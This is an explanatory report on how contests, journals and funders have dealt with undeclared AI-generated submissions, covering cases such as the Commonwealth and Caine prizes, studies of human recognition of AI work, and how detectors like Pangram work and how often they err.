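# How contests, journals and grant funders have handled undetected AI submissions

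## What judges and reviewers check, and what counts as an undetected AI submission

In May 2026 the literary magazine *Granta* published Jamir Nazir's "The Serpent in the Grove", the Caribbean winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. Readers and judges had picked the story from 7,806 entries. Six days after publication, Ethan Mollick, a University of Pennsylvania professor who works on AI, posted that it looked "100% AI generated", according to Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026). In *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update*, Farook (2026), the director-general of the foundation that runs the prize, wrote that at least seven people had read each winning story. After a month's review, the foundation said it was satisfied that AI had not written any of the winners, and Nazir later won the overall prize.

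Generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images or computer code on request, became good and cheap enough around 2022 to cause disputes over undetected AI submissions. Literary prizes, photography contests, scientific journals, programming competitions and grant funders have all had to deal with these disputes since. They all have procedures for deciding how good a submission is, but few had much of a procedure for establishing its provenance, which is where it came from and how somebody made it.

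### Procedures for judging merit

The Commonwealth prize is a fair example of how a literary jury works. According to the Commonwealth Foundation's *Commonwealth Short Story Prize 2026* page, a team of readers cuts the entries to a longlist of 200. A chair and five judges, one for each region, then choose a shortlist of about 25, five regional winners from those, and one overall winner. The judges read without knowing the writers' names. Under the previous year's rules, the Commonwealth Foundation's *2025 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Eligibility and entry rules* (2024), the organisers asked for proof of citizenship before choosing winners, but writers accepted the condition that the story was their own work simply by entering. The rules did not mention AI. The Bristol Short Story Prize also has its entries judged anonymously and requires entrants to agree to a set of rules.

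There are good reasons to judge entries anonymously, chiefly fairness to unknown writers. But anonymity also removes most of the evidence a judge could use to assess who or what wrote a story, because a judge who doesn't know the writer's name can't compare the story with the writer's other work. After accusations of AI use, Farook (2026) wrote in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* that until a reliable way of detecting AI exists, the prize "must operate on the principle of trust".

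Journals rely on peer review, the assessment of a manuscript by other specialists before publication. An editor first decides whether the manuscript deserves review, and may reject it without one (desk rejection). Otherwise, outside experts criticise it and make recommendations, which the editor is free to ignore. *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, guidance from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), asks editors to base decisions on a manuscript's relevance, originality, quality and contribution to the evidence. A paper can meet all of these standards whether a person or an AI wrote it. The guidance also requires reviewers to keep manuscripts confidential, which may stop a reviewer who suspects AI use from uploading the text to an outside detector, software that estimates from a text or image alone whether AI produced it. The Commonwealth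 prize gave a similar reason for not running detectors on unpublished fiction.

In *Peer review beyond trust*, Eggleton, head of peer review at IOP Publishing, writes that journals have for decades trusted reviewers to be who they claim to be, independent and competent, and that journals now need to back that trust with verification.

Programming contests often use an online judge, a system that runs each program on hidden tests and accepts or rejects it without human review. A correct program passes no matter who wrote it. The ranking depends mostly on how many problems a contestant has solved and how fast. Contests held in a supervised room have always had some control over who writes the programs, but contests that people enter from home rely on contestants' word that they wrote their own.

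Unlike contest juries and journal reviewers, grant panels judge work that nobody has done yet. Specialists read a written proposal and typically score it for the importance of the question, the soundness of the plan and the applicant's record. The panel ranks the proposals, and the funder pays for as many as the budget allows. Panels therefore consider who the applicant is, which anonymous juries do not. But while a strong publication record is evidence that the applicant could carry out the project, it is weak evidence about who wrote the proposal.

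### Generated, assisted, undeclared

A work is AI-generated if an AI system made all or most of it, even if a person chose the prompt or lightly edited the result. It is AI-assisted if a person made it and used AI for part of the job, such as editing, translation or ideas. *Award-Winning AI Literature*, Yu's running list of such cases, includes a Japanese prizewinner of each kind, going by their authors' accounts. Rie Kudan, who won the Akutagawa Prize with *Sympathy Tower Tokyo*, eventually said that ChatGPT had contributed about one page out of 143. AI made a large majority of the web novel that won the AlphaPolis fantasy grand prize in 2025, according to its author.

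The STM Association's *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025), from a trade body of academic publishers, distinguishes nine uses of AI in preparing a paper. They range from polishing the language, which authors need not disclose under the association's earlier guidelines, to passing off AI output as original research data, which those guidelines recommend prohibiting. Translation, drafting, drawing graphs and finding references fall in between, and the association leaves publishers to decide which to permit and which authors must declare.

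Using AI is therefore not misconduct in itself. "Undeclared AI use" means AI use that the submitter did not report to the institution, whether or not the rules required it, and the term does not imply wrongdoing. The Chinese lawyer Li Yunkai, interviewed by the *Beijing News* reporter 徐 (2026) in *AI作品接连获奖风波背后*, similarly says that the judgment depends on what the contest is comparing, what its rules say and whether the entrant was candid. Li adds that in photography or calligraphy, where the point is that a person made the work, an AI-generated entry usually amounts to a false declaration even if no rule mentions AI.

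In this report, an undetected AI submission is one whose undeclared AI use no one at the institution notices during judging. That use may well be discovered later. Every known example was, which makes these submissions hard to count.

### How cases come to light

Sometimes the submitter reveals that an entry was made with AI. In 2023 the Sony World Photography Awards gave a prize in the creative category to a black-and-white picture of an older woman embracing a younger one. Boris Eldagsen had made it with the image generator DALL-E 2. Scientific American's *How This AI Image Won a Major Photography Competition* reports that he entered it as a "cheeky monkey", to start an argument about AI and art.

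People online exposed the first-prize picture in a public photography contest in Hohhot, in northern China, as AI-generated. The picture shows three sanitation workers resting on a bench. They pointed out that the writing on the workers' vests was gibberish, that one hand held a kettle unnaturally and that the three workers seemed to share a face. On 14 July 2026 the city federation that ran the contest confirmed that the picture was AI-generated and withdrew the award. It also admitted that the case had exposed shortcomings in its judging standards, according to Global Times' *First-prize winner in city photography contest disqualified* (2026). That October, outside scientists exposed the use of AI in the winning video of a Nikon microscopy contest, as TechSpot's *Nikon photography contest winner loses title* (2026) reports, though the entrant maintained that AI had only improved the visualisation.

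An institution can also discover the AI use itself. The organisers of a 2024 poetry competition for migrant writers in Singapore announced eight winners, then recalled the whole list and said that three of the winning entries were AI-generated. Yu notes that their review relied partly on two detectors, so the finding is only as reliable as those scores and any other evidence the organisers had. The organisers of a student game-making contest in Australia confirmed in November 2026 that that year's event would be the last because of generative AI, according to Slashdot's *Australian STEM Videogame Challenge Canceled Due To AI* (2026).

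Other cases remain disputed. In January 2026, viewers suspected that the top picture in a Chinese hotel brand's photography contest was AI-generated. Customer service replied that the picture "did not meet the originality rules" and cancelled the result. 徐 reports that the organiser never publicly confirmed whether AI had made it. In the Commonwealth case, by contrast, the institution reached a clear finding, but some outsiders did not accept it.

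News reports tend to conflate allegations, admissions, detector scores and institutional findings, all of which can appear within a day. On 15 July 2026, people online alleged that a prizewinning piece of calligraphy in Dongguan was AI-generated, citing its same-sized characters and identical punctuation marks. The entrant denied that AI had made the whole piece but admitted producing the lettering in Photoshop. The city office in charge found that the piece was AI-generated and removed it from the list. Someone who read only the finding would not know that the entrant contested it, while the admission alone would make the case seem to be about Photoshop.

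A review's findings can also contradict a detector's score. A detector flagged almost all of "The Blue Fighter", the story by Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza that won the 2026 Caine Prize for African Writing. Kundizeza denied using AI. In November, after a review of the drafts, the trustees found no evidence of generative AI and confirmed the award, according to the Caine Prize's *Press* page. Every detector has a false positive rate, the share of human-made works it wrongly flags, and a score on one story can't show whether that story is one of them.

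### Why a list of scandals gives no rate

The number of exposed cases can't establish whether undeclared AI use is common or rare. Suppose a contest receives *N* entries, a share *p* of them contains undeclared AI use, and somebody eventually exposes a share *d* of those. The number of exposed cases is then *N* × *p* × *d*. Ten exposed cases among 10,000 entries could mean that ten entries contained undeclared AI use and all were exposed, or that a thousand did and one in a hundred was exposed. Nobody can calculate *p* from the count without knowing *d*, and *d* is unknown because nobody knows how many submissions went undetected. Mistaken accusations also inflate the count.

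Exposure isn't random either. The Commonwealth prize publishes its shortlist, so the public could read about 25 of the 7,806 stories, or 0.3 per cent, and had no chance to spot any AI use in the rest. Clumsy work is also more likely to be exposed than skilful work. Without the gibberish on the vests, the Hohhot picture might still have its prize. The known cases also understate how often judges do their job properly, because there is no record when a first-round reader rejects a lifeless machine-made story.

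*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) examines Amazon reviews in which readers say they suspect AI authorship. It leaves open whether the suspicions come from readers who can recognise AI prose, readers who can't, or both.

AI use can be measured against a known total in at least two ways, though each measures something slightly different. One is to run a detector over every text in a set. *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (Kejera, 2026) recounts that someone ran all the prize's winning stories since 2012 through the detector Pangram, which flagged work by three writers. That count can be turned into an estimate of AI use only with a trustworthy error rate. Another way is to let entrants use AI and count the entries that did. Japan's Hoshi Shinichi award permits AI, and by Yu's account its organisers classed 491 of 2,107 entries in the latest round as partly AI-created. That is nearly a quarter,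 but people probably use AI more when the rules allow it.

The remaining way is to plant AI work and see whether judges let it through. In 2023 the organiser of a science fiction contest in Jiangsu, China, invited Shen Yang to enter a story whose title, prose, illustrations and pen name came from an AI, and didn't tell the judges. The story won a second prize, but Yu reports that 18 stories shared second prize and that 90 of roughly 200 entries won something, which makes the result less damning. Researchers also planted work in 2025, when they sent papers by the AI Scientist system to a scientific workshop. Such tests can show how often judges let known AI work through, but not how much AI work people submit without disclosing it.

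### Missing the origin and missing the flaws

A jury can be wrong about how a picture was made and still be right about its quality. People often miss this when an AI-generated picture wins a prize, and conclude that the jury can't tell good work from bad. The Sony judges did not recognise that Eldagsen's image was AI-generated, but they may have been right that it was haunting. Smithsonian Magazine's *How a Real Photo of a Flamingo Snuck Into—and Won* describes the opposite mistake. In 2024 a photographer working as Miles Astray won in the AI category of a photography competition with a real photograph of a flamingo, which was no worse a picture because the judges were wrong about its origin.

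The Hohhot case is different because gibberish lettering and triplicate faces are defects in a documentary photograph whatever produced them, so judges who looked closely had reason to object without holding any view about AI. Fabricated references, which cite works that do not exist, are also defects whatever their source. Language models commonly produce them, and Eggleton cites a study in *The Lancet* that found a twelvefold rise in them over three years. A reviewer can catch a fabricated reference by looking it up, and missing one is a more serious lapse in a scientific journal than failing to guess that a chatbot tidied the prose.

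An online judge is very good at rejecting wrong programs, within the limits of its tests, but it has no information about who wrote the correct ones.

How much each failure matters depends on the institution. In a prize or contest, an undetected AI submission usually harms the person who would otherwise have had the place, however good the AI work was. In a journal or funding programme, the larger danger is a false result or a project with little substance. Missed flaws are more worrying than missed AI authorship as evidence about whether experts can oversee capable AI, because an expert who reliably finds the gap in a proof is still providing oversight, even if they can't tell that a machine wrote it.

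### The checks

Most of what institutions have tried is aimed at provenance, and only some of it at quality:

- Judges and reviewers can rely on their own eye for machine-made prose or images.
- Organisers can run submissions through a detector and look into the ones it flags.
- They can ask for process evidence, which means drafts, notes, file histories and interviews that show how a work was made.
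- Photography contests can request the RAW file, the unprocessed sensor data that a camera saves, or look for content credentials, signed data attached to a file that records the device or software that made or changed it.
- Reviewers can scrutinise the content, by looking up the references or checking whether the data and the argument hold together.
- Programming contests can put contestants in a supervised room, or compare their programs for suspicious similarity.
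- Funders can cap the number of applications that one person may submit, which limits the volume without identifying any AI work.
- Any institution can permit AI and require people to disclose it, which leaves authorship on trust but asks a more specific question.

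## How well experts recognise AI work by eye

The simplest way to catch an AI submission is for a judge or reviewer to notice that it looks machine-made. Researchers test how well people can do this by asking them to sort an unlabelled mix of AI-generated and human work. If half the items are AI-generated, guessing would get about 50% right. In most studies from 2025 and 2026, people scored not far above that, including people who know the field well. Some groups did much better, and with text the best of them were people who often write with AI.

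### Poems, papers and pictures

Readers tell AI poems from human ones about as well as they would by guessing. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), 50 readers each sorted six poems, three by established poets and three by an AI, and got 51% right. In *Who Wrote This Line?* (2026), four readers with more than ten years of literature education also averaged 51% on classical Chinese poems. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 230 people read ten poems, five by poets such as Shakespeare and Dickinson and five by ChatGPT 3.5. Those readers were right 47.3% of the time. They judged the AI's poems to be human work more often than the poets' own, and rated them higher. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), a study of Czech verse, found no evidence that knowing the poets improved people's guesses.

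Fiction may be a little easier. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026), a systematic review of 30 studies, includes one in which 576 Hungarian readers correctly identified the source of narrative texts 66% of the time.

Hack, Resnik and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence without consensus?*, gave eight urologists 60 abstracts covering 15 published studies. Each study had its original abstract and one each from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The urologists correctly identified 49.3% of the AI abstracts and 62.4% of the human ones. Their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy, and they agreed on which abstracts looked artificial no more than chance would predict (an agreement score of −0.009, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). An editor therefore couldn't have reliably identified the AI abstracts by trusting the confident reviewers or by taking a vote.

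Seven of those eight urologists were still in training, and an abstract gives a reader little text to judge. But in another study that Ramos reviews, 20 experienced surgeons who read full manuscripts of about 2,500 words did hardly better, at 54%.

Physicists did better with research proposals. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), four reviewers correctly identified 79% of the AI-written proposals and 72% of the human ones, though some reviewers were much better than others. The strongest AI models classified all 32 proposals correctly, so the texts contained signs of their origin that the physicists missed.

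Early tests on abstracts by the first ChatGPT models had results that were just as mixed. Hack and colleagues report that reviewers in a 2023 test correctly identified 68% of the AI abstracts. In *A Study on Distinguishing ChatGPT-Generated and Human-Written Orthopaedic Abstracts by Reviewers*, three orthopaedics professors got 32% right, well below chance, while one reader from outside the field got 76%.

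Results for images vary more. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), 1,664 people each judged 20 portraits and averaged 85.2% correct. In Pavão's *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), 165 people judged 20 images at a time and averaged 54%. Chen and colleagues' main data come from a public test on a blog, in which 11,123 people judged 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, and averaged 60.6%. The choice of pictures probably explains much of the gap. Pavão picked difficult cases, and the blogger left out AI pictures with garbled text or malformed hands. A contest entrant can also pick the best of many attempts, so the harder tests are probably closer to what a photography jury faces.

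Ramos concludes that people don't reliably beat chance. That is fair as an average, but the conclusion partly reflects how small the studies are. Ramos calculated margins of error from the number of judges, so a study with two judges could not show that they beat chance, however accurate they were. In one such study, two people who rate applications to a physical therapy programme identified AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy.

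### Familiarity with AI output

The best evidence that experience with AI matters comes from Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*. They hired nine people to read short non-fiction articles from American publications, mixed with an equal number of AI articles written to the same titles. In a first batch of 60 articles, the four readers who rarely or never used language models for writing flagged 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing, yet they were confident in their answers. The five who often used language models for writing flagged 93% of the AI articles and about 4% of the human ones.

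These five then read four more batches, which included articles by a newer model, o1-pro, and articles the researchers had disguised as human writing. Nobody trained the five readers or told them which answers were wrong. Across all 300 articles, their majority vote was wrong once.

The group had only five people, though, and the researchers recruited four of them because their backgrounds resembled that of the first, who had performed exceptionally well. Their accuracy also varied. One took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and so caught only 17% of o1-pro's articles and none of the disguised ones.

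Even an excellent reader would wrongly flag many writers in a real contest, where most entries may be human. Suppose a prize receives 7,806 entries, as the Commonwealth prize did, and 1% are AI-generated. One reader with this group's first-batch accuracy would flag about 72 of the 78 AI stories and about 309 of the human ones, so about four in five of the flagged writers would be innocent. A majority vote is much safer. The five readers' majority vote was correct on all 150 human articles, although with a sample that size the true error rate could still be as high as about 2%. A prize could afford such a panel for its shortlist, but hardly for every entry.

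Knowing about art and knowing about AI both seem to help people recognise AI pictures. In the blog test, people who called art their job or greatest passion got 66.9% right, compared with 59.0% for people with no familiarity with art. People who regularly generate or critique AI images got 64.9%, compared with 58.1% for people new to them. In *ArtBrain* (2024), knowledge of AI art helped more than knowledge of human art. Professional artists did better than ordinary users in *Organic or Diffused* (2024), but still misjudged about a quarter of the pictures.

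People can learn some of this skill. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), 254 Czech speakers tried to pick the human text out of pairs. Those who were told after each answer whether they were right became more accurate and better at knowing when they were unsure. They had started with mistaken ideas about AI prose, including how stiff it would be. Few judges get this kind of feedback, because nobody tells them which past entries were AI-generated.

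### The contest at Santa Barbara

In spring 2024 the University of California, Santa Barbara, ran a student short-story contest that accepted human, AI and mixed entries. Entrants had to document in a separate file how they made their stories, and the three judges did not see these files until they had chosen a winner. Park (2026) gives the head judge's account in *Creative Writing and AI*.

Of the 41 entries, 16 were human, four were wholly AI-generated and 21 were mixed. The judges had expected a contest of human against machine, and compared it beforehand to Garry Kasparov's chess match against Deep Blue. They wondered whether the AI stories would be clunky, but also hoped for a literary equivalent of the startling move that the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The four AI-generated stories were neither clunky nor startling, and all scored in the middle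 of the range. The winner, "Stargazers", was a mixed entry. Its author drafted it in Chinese and English, then used Claude 3 Sonnet to translate it and elaborate the descriptions.

A student spent 15 to 30 hours writing a story called "Being Ashore is a Trap" without any AI. Its English sounded slightly odd, and all three judges felt certain that it involved a lot of AI. "Echoes of Steel and Flesh" sounded more natural, but AI generated all of it in under an hour.

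One contest can't establish Park's conclusion that telling human from machine work is "virtually impossible". It had four AI-generated stories and mostly novice entrants, and there is no reported tally of the judges' guesses. But three experienced readers agreed, felt certain and were wrong, which is a good warning against relying on unanimity. If the contest had banned AI, they could have denied an honest student a place.

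### What people look for, and why it fades

Russell and colleagues asked their readers to explain each decision. The experienced readers mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, citing words that language models overuse, such as "testament", "crucial" and "vibrant". They also noticed sentence patterns ("it's not just this, it's that"), lists of exactly three things, vaguely optimistic endings and quotations in which every speaker sounds the same. Only one noticed the repeated names, although 63% of GPT-4o's articles included an Emily or a Sarah. The inexperienced readers relied on less reliable cues. They took any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI, and thought that people write more grammatically than AI does, when the reverse is true.

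People check pictures for extra fingers, impossible objects and garbled lettering, such as that on the workers' vests in the Hohhot photograph. Looking for small errors was the most common strategy in the blog test, but those who used it got only 61.9% right because the pictures no longer had obvious errors.

Such cues fade partly because newer models make fewer mistakes. The professional artists in *Organic or Diffused* fell below 70% accuracy on images from Midjourney v6 and DALL-E 3, which imitated human styles better than the other generators. Cues also differ from model to model. One of Russell and colleagues' experts relied heavily on words that ChatGPT uses often and did worse on articles by Claude, catching 80% of them and wrongly flagging 30% of the human articles mixed in with them. Hack and colleagues' urologists recognised 57% of GPT-5.5's abstracts but only 40% of Claude's. In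 *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), people correctly identified 89% of the portraits by Google's Imagen 3 and 80% of those by ChatGPT-4o.

Users can also remove the cues by fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on chosen texts. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of individual authors. This removed many of the clichés that mark ordinary chatbot prose, at a median cost of $81 per author.

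Differences in narrative choices may last longer than differences in style. *StoryScope* (2026) compares human and AI stories written to 10,272 shared prompts. Software could still tell the stories apart by their narrative choices after editing had removed the differences in style. A judge may not be able to do the same. One difference is that human writers make rarer choices on average, which is easier to see across thousands of stories than in a single one.

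### Reading for merit

The people in these experiments knew that some of the work was AI-generated and, unlike most judges, were trying to find it. Even at Santa Barbara, where the judges knew that some entries were AI-generated, Park found that the question of authorship "slipped quickly to the background" once the reading began. One small study in Ramos's review suggests how much a warning matters. Among 21 women who chatted with either a person or an AI, those who knew that their partner might be an AI identified it correctly 85% of the time, against 52% for those who didn't. Judges who expect AI work can also mistake human work for it, as when the judges of an AI category gave a prize to a real photograph of a flamingo.

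People are also less suspicious of works they like. In the blog test, respondents judged their favourite picture human-made 76.6% of the time, while everyone else judged the same pictures human-made 54.6% of the time. The gap was about as large for AI-generated favourites. Even among people who said they loathed AI art, 37% chose an AI-generated favourite and believed that a person had made it. The respondents were blog readers, not jurors, and the data can't show whether liking a picture leads people to think it human-made or the other way round. But if jurors are similar, they are least likely to question the entry they like best.

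Judging submissions on merit offers some protection, because bad AI writing loses on quality alone. Chakrabarty and colleagues showed pairs of short literary excerpts, one human and one AI, to 28 writers from American creative-writing programmes and 516 general readers, without saying which was which. When the AI had worked only from a prompt, the writers' odds of choosing its excerpt as the better written were about an eighth of their odds of choosing the human one. General readers leaned towards the AI. A jury of writers might therefore reject ordinary chatbot prose for its quality, without recognising it as AI work.

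Once the models were fine-tuned, however, the writers also preferred the quality of the AI excerpts, by an estimated 58% to 42%. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), many writers who learned they had preferred AI text said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing.

### Did readers catch what juries missed?

In Hohhot, members of the public noticed what the jury had overlooked and pointed to defects that anyone could check. Accusers of the Commonwealth and Caine winners relied instead on style and detector scores, and both prizes rejected the accusations after reviewing drafts.

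Neither the Commonwealth case nor the Caine case cleanly tests whether readers can recognise AI writing by eye, because detector results played a part in both. An early accuser of the Commonwealth story, writing in the New Statesman, describes finding it by chance on X and feeling certain within a few sentences that GPT had written it. The accuser uses AI heavily, like Russell and colleagues' best readers, and named similar cues: the "not X, but Y" construction and similes that don't quite make sense. But the essay also relies on a score from the detector Pangram, and many other readers shared detector results, according to Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026). The accusation against the Caine winner came from an article in *The Atlantic* that reported a Pangram result, according to Mutsaka's *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author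 of AI writing allegations* (2026).

The number of readers also matters. If each reader independently has a probability *q* of suspecting a story and saying so, the chance that at least one of *n* readers speaks up is 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *q* is 1% for an AI-generated story, that chance is about 7% with seven prize readers and almost 100% with a thousand members of the public, even though each member of the public is no more perceptive than a prize reader.

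The same arithmetic applies to mistakes. If one reader in a thousand wrongly takes a particular human story for AI, an audience of a thousand will produce at least one accusation 63% of the time, and an audience of 5,000 will do so 99% of the time. An accusation from someone in a large audience is therefore weak evidence, much weaker than a majority vote of a few good readers chosen in advance, because nobody counts the thousands who read the story and suspected nothing. Readers who come to the story after an accusation has spread don't judge it independently, because they already know that someone suspects AI.

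Wrong accusations of AI use mostly go uncounted. Matatov, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the Prevalence and Dynamics of AI-Generated Media in Art Subreddits*, studied 57 art communities on Reddit up to the end of 2023. Accusations persisted even as openly declared AI posts dwindled, but the researchers did not check whether the accusers were right. In the Amazon reviews in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, some readers use "AI-generated" as a generic complaint about shallow or formulaic writing. Other readers' complaints deserve far more weight because they independently report concrete evidence about the same book, such as leftover chatbot responses or an author who doesn't exist.

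The mistakes may also affect some groups more than others. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) describes an autistic professor who was wrongly accused of using AI to write emails, and an autistic student who thought her "formulaic" style had made her a target. Mutsaka reports that after the Caine accusation, some people asked whether critics were unfairly singling out Black authors.

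*But Can You Draw It Live?* (Shen, Carrera and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese community of illustrators and their customers that has stopped relying on the finished picture to settle disputes over AI use. An accuser challenges the artist to draw something new on a livestream, often with money at stake, and members vote on whether the artist could have made the disputed work. None of the 17 people interviewed described a bet that the artist had won, though only three of them were accused artists. One of those three had reported cyberbullying to the police.

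*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) provides a rare check on accusations of AI writing. Authors at the machine-learning conference ICLR said that 58 of the peer reviews they received were AI-written, and the detector Pangram classed 86.2% of those reviews as fully AI-generated and only 3.4% as fully human. The accusers were mostly AI researchers reading comments on their own papers, which gave them advantages that a reader of short stories lacks, and the figures are only as reliable as the detector.

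## How detection software works and how far its scores can be trusted

Critics cited scores from Pangram, the detector in the ICLR test, against the Commonwealth and Caine winners. Both prizes later cleared their winners. The weight a score deserves in such a dispute depends on how the software produces it and how often it is wrong about that kind of text.

### How a classifier learns

Pangram is a trained classifier, a neural network that learns from labelled examples, rather than from a list of suspicious words, to sort texts into categories. In *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024), Emi and Spero, who founded the company that sells Pangram, describe how they built an early version.

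The developers started with about 28 million documents written by people, including books, product reviews, scientific papers and 300,000 pieces of creative writing. All dated from 2021 or earlier, so hardly any could contain AI text. For each human document they used, they had language models write a "synthetic mirror" on the same topic and at about the same length. A four-star review of a restaurant, for example, would be paired with an AI-generated four-star review of the same restaurant. Without this matching, the network could have learned to separate human from AI text by topic or length alone. They also removed obvious giveaways from the AI text, such as the opening line "here is an essay".

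Beyond about 40,000 examples per genre, training on more of these pairs hardly helped, because most were already easy for the network to classify. Emi and Spero therefore ran the partly trained network over the rest of the human documents and picked out ones it wrongly flagged as AI. They had language models write mirrors of those too, added both to the training set and retrained the network, repeating the cycle for as long as it helped. On human documents kept out of training, the false positive rate fell from 2.29% to 0.02%, and for creative writing it fell from 1.51% to 0.02%.

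The finished program measures whether a text looks more like the AI examples or the human ones. It has no information about who wrote the text, so a person who writes very much like a chatbot will get a high score. Detectors can also mistake AI text for human writing. *Pangram 4 review* (Kharisma, 2026) cites research in which this happened with the output of "base" models, which are language models that have not yet had the further training that turns them into chatbots.

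### What the percentage means

In May 2026 an X user ran Nazir's story through Pangram's detector, which flagged it as 100% AI-generated (Pangram, 2026). That figure is the share of the text that the software classified as AI-generated, not the probability that AI wrote the story. Another document might be reported as 80.2% AI-generated, 15.8% AI-assisted and 4% human.

According to Kharisma, the current version, Pangram 4, calculates these shares by cutting a long text into overlapping windows of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) and labelling every token as human, AI-assisted or AI-generated. It then smooths the labels so that they change only at the ends of sentences. It also gives an overall score, which is the probability of "AI-generated" plus half the probability of "AI-assisted". The company warns in its documentation that this score is not the probability that the displayed label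 is right, and that the accompanying confidence rating (high, medium or low) is not "a calibrated probability estimate". If an estimate is calibrated, about 90 of every 100 texts rated 90% likely to be AI are AI.

Pangram's scores are easy to misread because their meaning has changed. AI News Audit's *AI Detection Metrics Explained* describes one Pangram percentage as the probability that an article contains AI-generated text. Pangram says that since version 3.0 the score has measured the "strength" of the AI's involvement. The model card *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) defines a score between 0.5 and 0.75 as "moderately AI-assisted". A score of 0.6 is therefore an estimate of how much AI contributed, not a 60% chance of cheating.

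Labels on individual sentences are weaker evidence than the label on a whole document. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) reports trials in which identical sentences changed category when the surrounding text changed. Pangram also classed a 2024 article as 93% human, although the article openly quoted long passages from ChatGPT, and it labelled some segments containing those passages human with high confidence.

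### Predictability, watermarks and asking a chatbot

Many older detectors measured how predictable a text is, usually by calculating its perplexity. A language model assigns a probability to each word given the words before it, and AI text tends to consist of words with high probabilities. If a text has *n* words and the model gives the *i*-th word probability *p*<sub>*i*</sub>, perplexity is exp(−(1/*n*) × Σ ln *p*<sub>*i*</sub>). If every word had a probability of one in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Lower values mean more predictable text. The first version of GPTZero combined perplexity with "burstiness", the amount by which perplexity varies through the text. Another method, DetectGPT, makes small changes to a passage and checks whether the original was more probable than the altered versions.

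Human writing can be predictable too. Emi and Spero point out that perplexity methods mistake the Declaration of Independence for AI writing because language models have seen it in training. Such weaknesses gave detectors a poor reputation early on. A much-cited 2023 paper, mentioned by Indicator, tested 14 tools, not including Pangram, and found them "neither accurate nor reliable".

Watermarking requires the cooperation of whoever runs the AI model. In one scheme that Emi and Spero describe, the model favours a secret set of "green" tokens as it writes, and anyone who knows the set can count them. If half of all tokens are green, a person writing 1,000 tokens would use about 500 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 16. A text with 600 would be more than six standard deviations above that, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. Such a count is much better evidence than a text's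 resemblance to AI writing. But people can use a model without a watermark, or have a second model paraphrase the text, so the absence of a watermark is very weak evidence that a person wrote it.

A contest can also ask a chatbot whether AI wrote an entry. In May 2026 *Granta* did this with Nazir's story, using Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Claude replied that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human", according to Global Voices. *Granta* cautioned that an AI-generated critique of the writers "may conceivably itself reflect AI bias", The New World reports. Many people mocked the magazine for asking a chatbot.

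Seven months later, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, wrote that *Granta* had been "just a few months early". They gave 72 language models the same sample of documents and asked who had written them. GPT-4o (2024) was right 55% of the time, GPT-5.2 (2025) 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2, one of the newest, 94%. In a larger test, Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts. Gemini wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts and Pangram none. One of the researchers, Emi, co-founded Pangram, though the result does little to promote the company's product, since it puts general chatbots level with it.

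Accuracy depends heavily on the chatbot. In the same study, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrongly flagged about 14% of the human documents. In *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark for Multi-Granularity AI-Text Detection* (2026), Haiku, a small Claude model, correctly identified only 53% of unedited human abstracts. The study by Desai and colleagues therefore does not show that the answer *Granta* got was right, and the foundation later cleared the writer in question.

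Chatbots can explain their answers, which Pangram can't, but a plausible explanation may still be wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes reasoned that a text must predate language models because it mentioned an early date. When it reasoned this way about AI prose based on a person's ideas, its accuracy fell from 80% to 35%. Chatbots can also estimate whether the ideas in a text came from AI. A detector of AI prose can't, because a writer who takes a plot from a chatbot and tells it in their own words has written human prose.

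### Measured error rates

A detector can wrongly flag human work or miss AI work. Users can reduce the first error by raising the score at which a text counts as AI, but the detector will then miss more AI work. The economists Jabarian and Imas (2025) measured both errors in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, using 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and matching passages from four AI models. They declared no financial interest in the results. With the cut-off at 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages, Originality.ai about 0.1% and GPTZero 0.7%. Pangram missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the AI passages, depending on the model that wrote them, while Originality.ai missed between 2.7% and 37%. An old open-source classifier flagged 95% of the human passages, so error rates depend heavily on the detector used.

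Short texts, such as haiku, are harder for detectors to classify than longer ones, such as short stories, because they give the software very little to work with. Jabarian and Imas also tuned the cut-off for each genre to separate human from AI text as well as possible. Pangram's false positive rate was then zero on excerpts from novels, which averaged 967 words, and 0.5% on Amazon reviews, which averaged 80. Among passages under 50 words, its false positive rate reached 2.5% for restaurant reviews.

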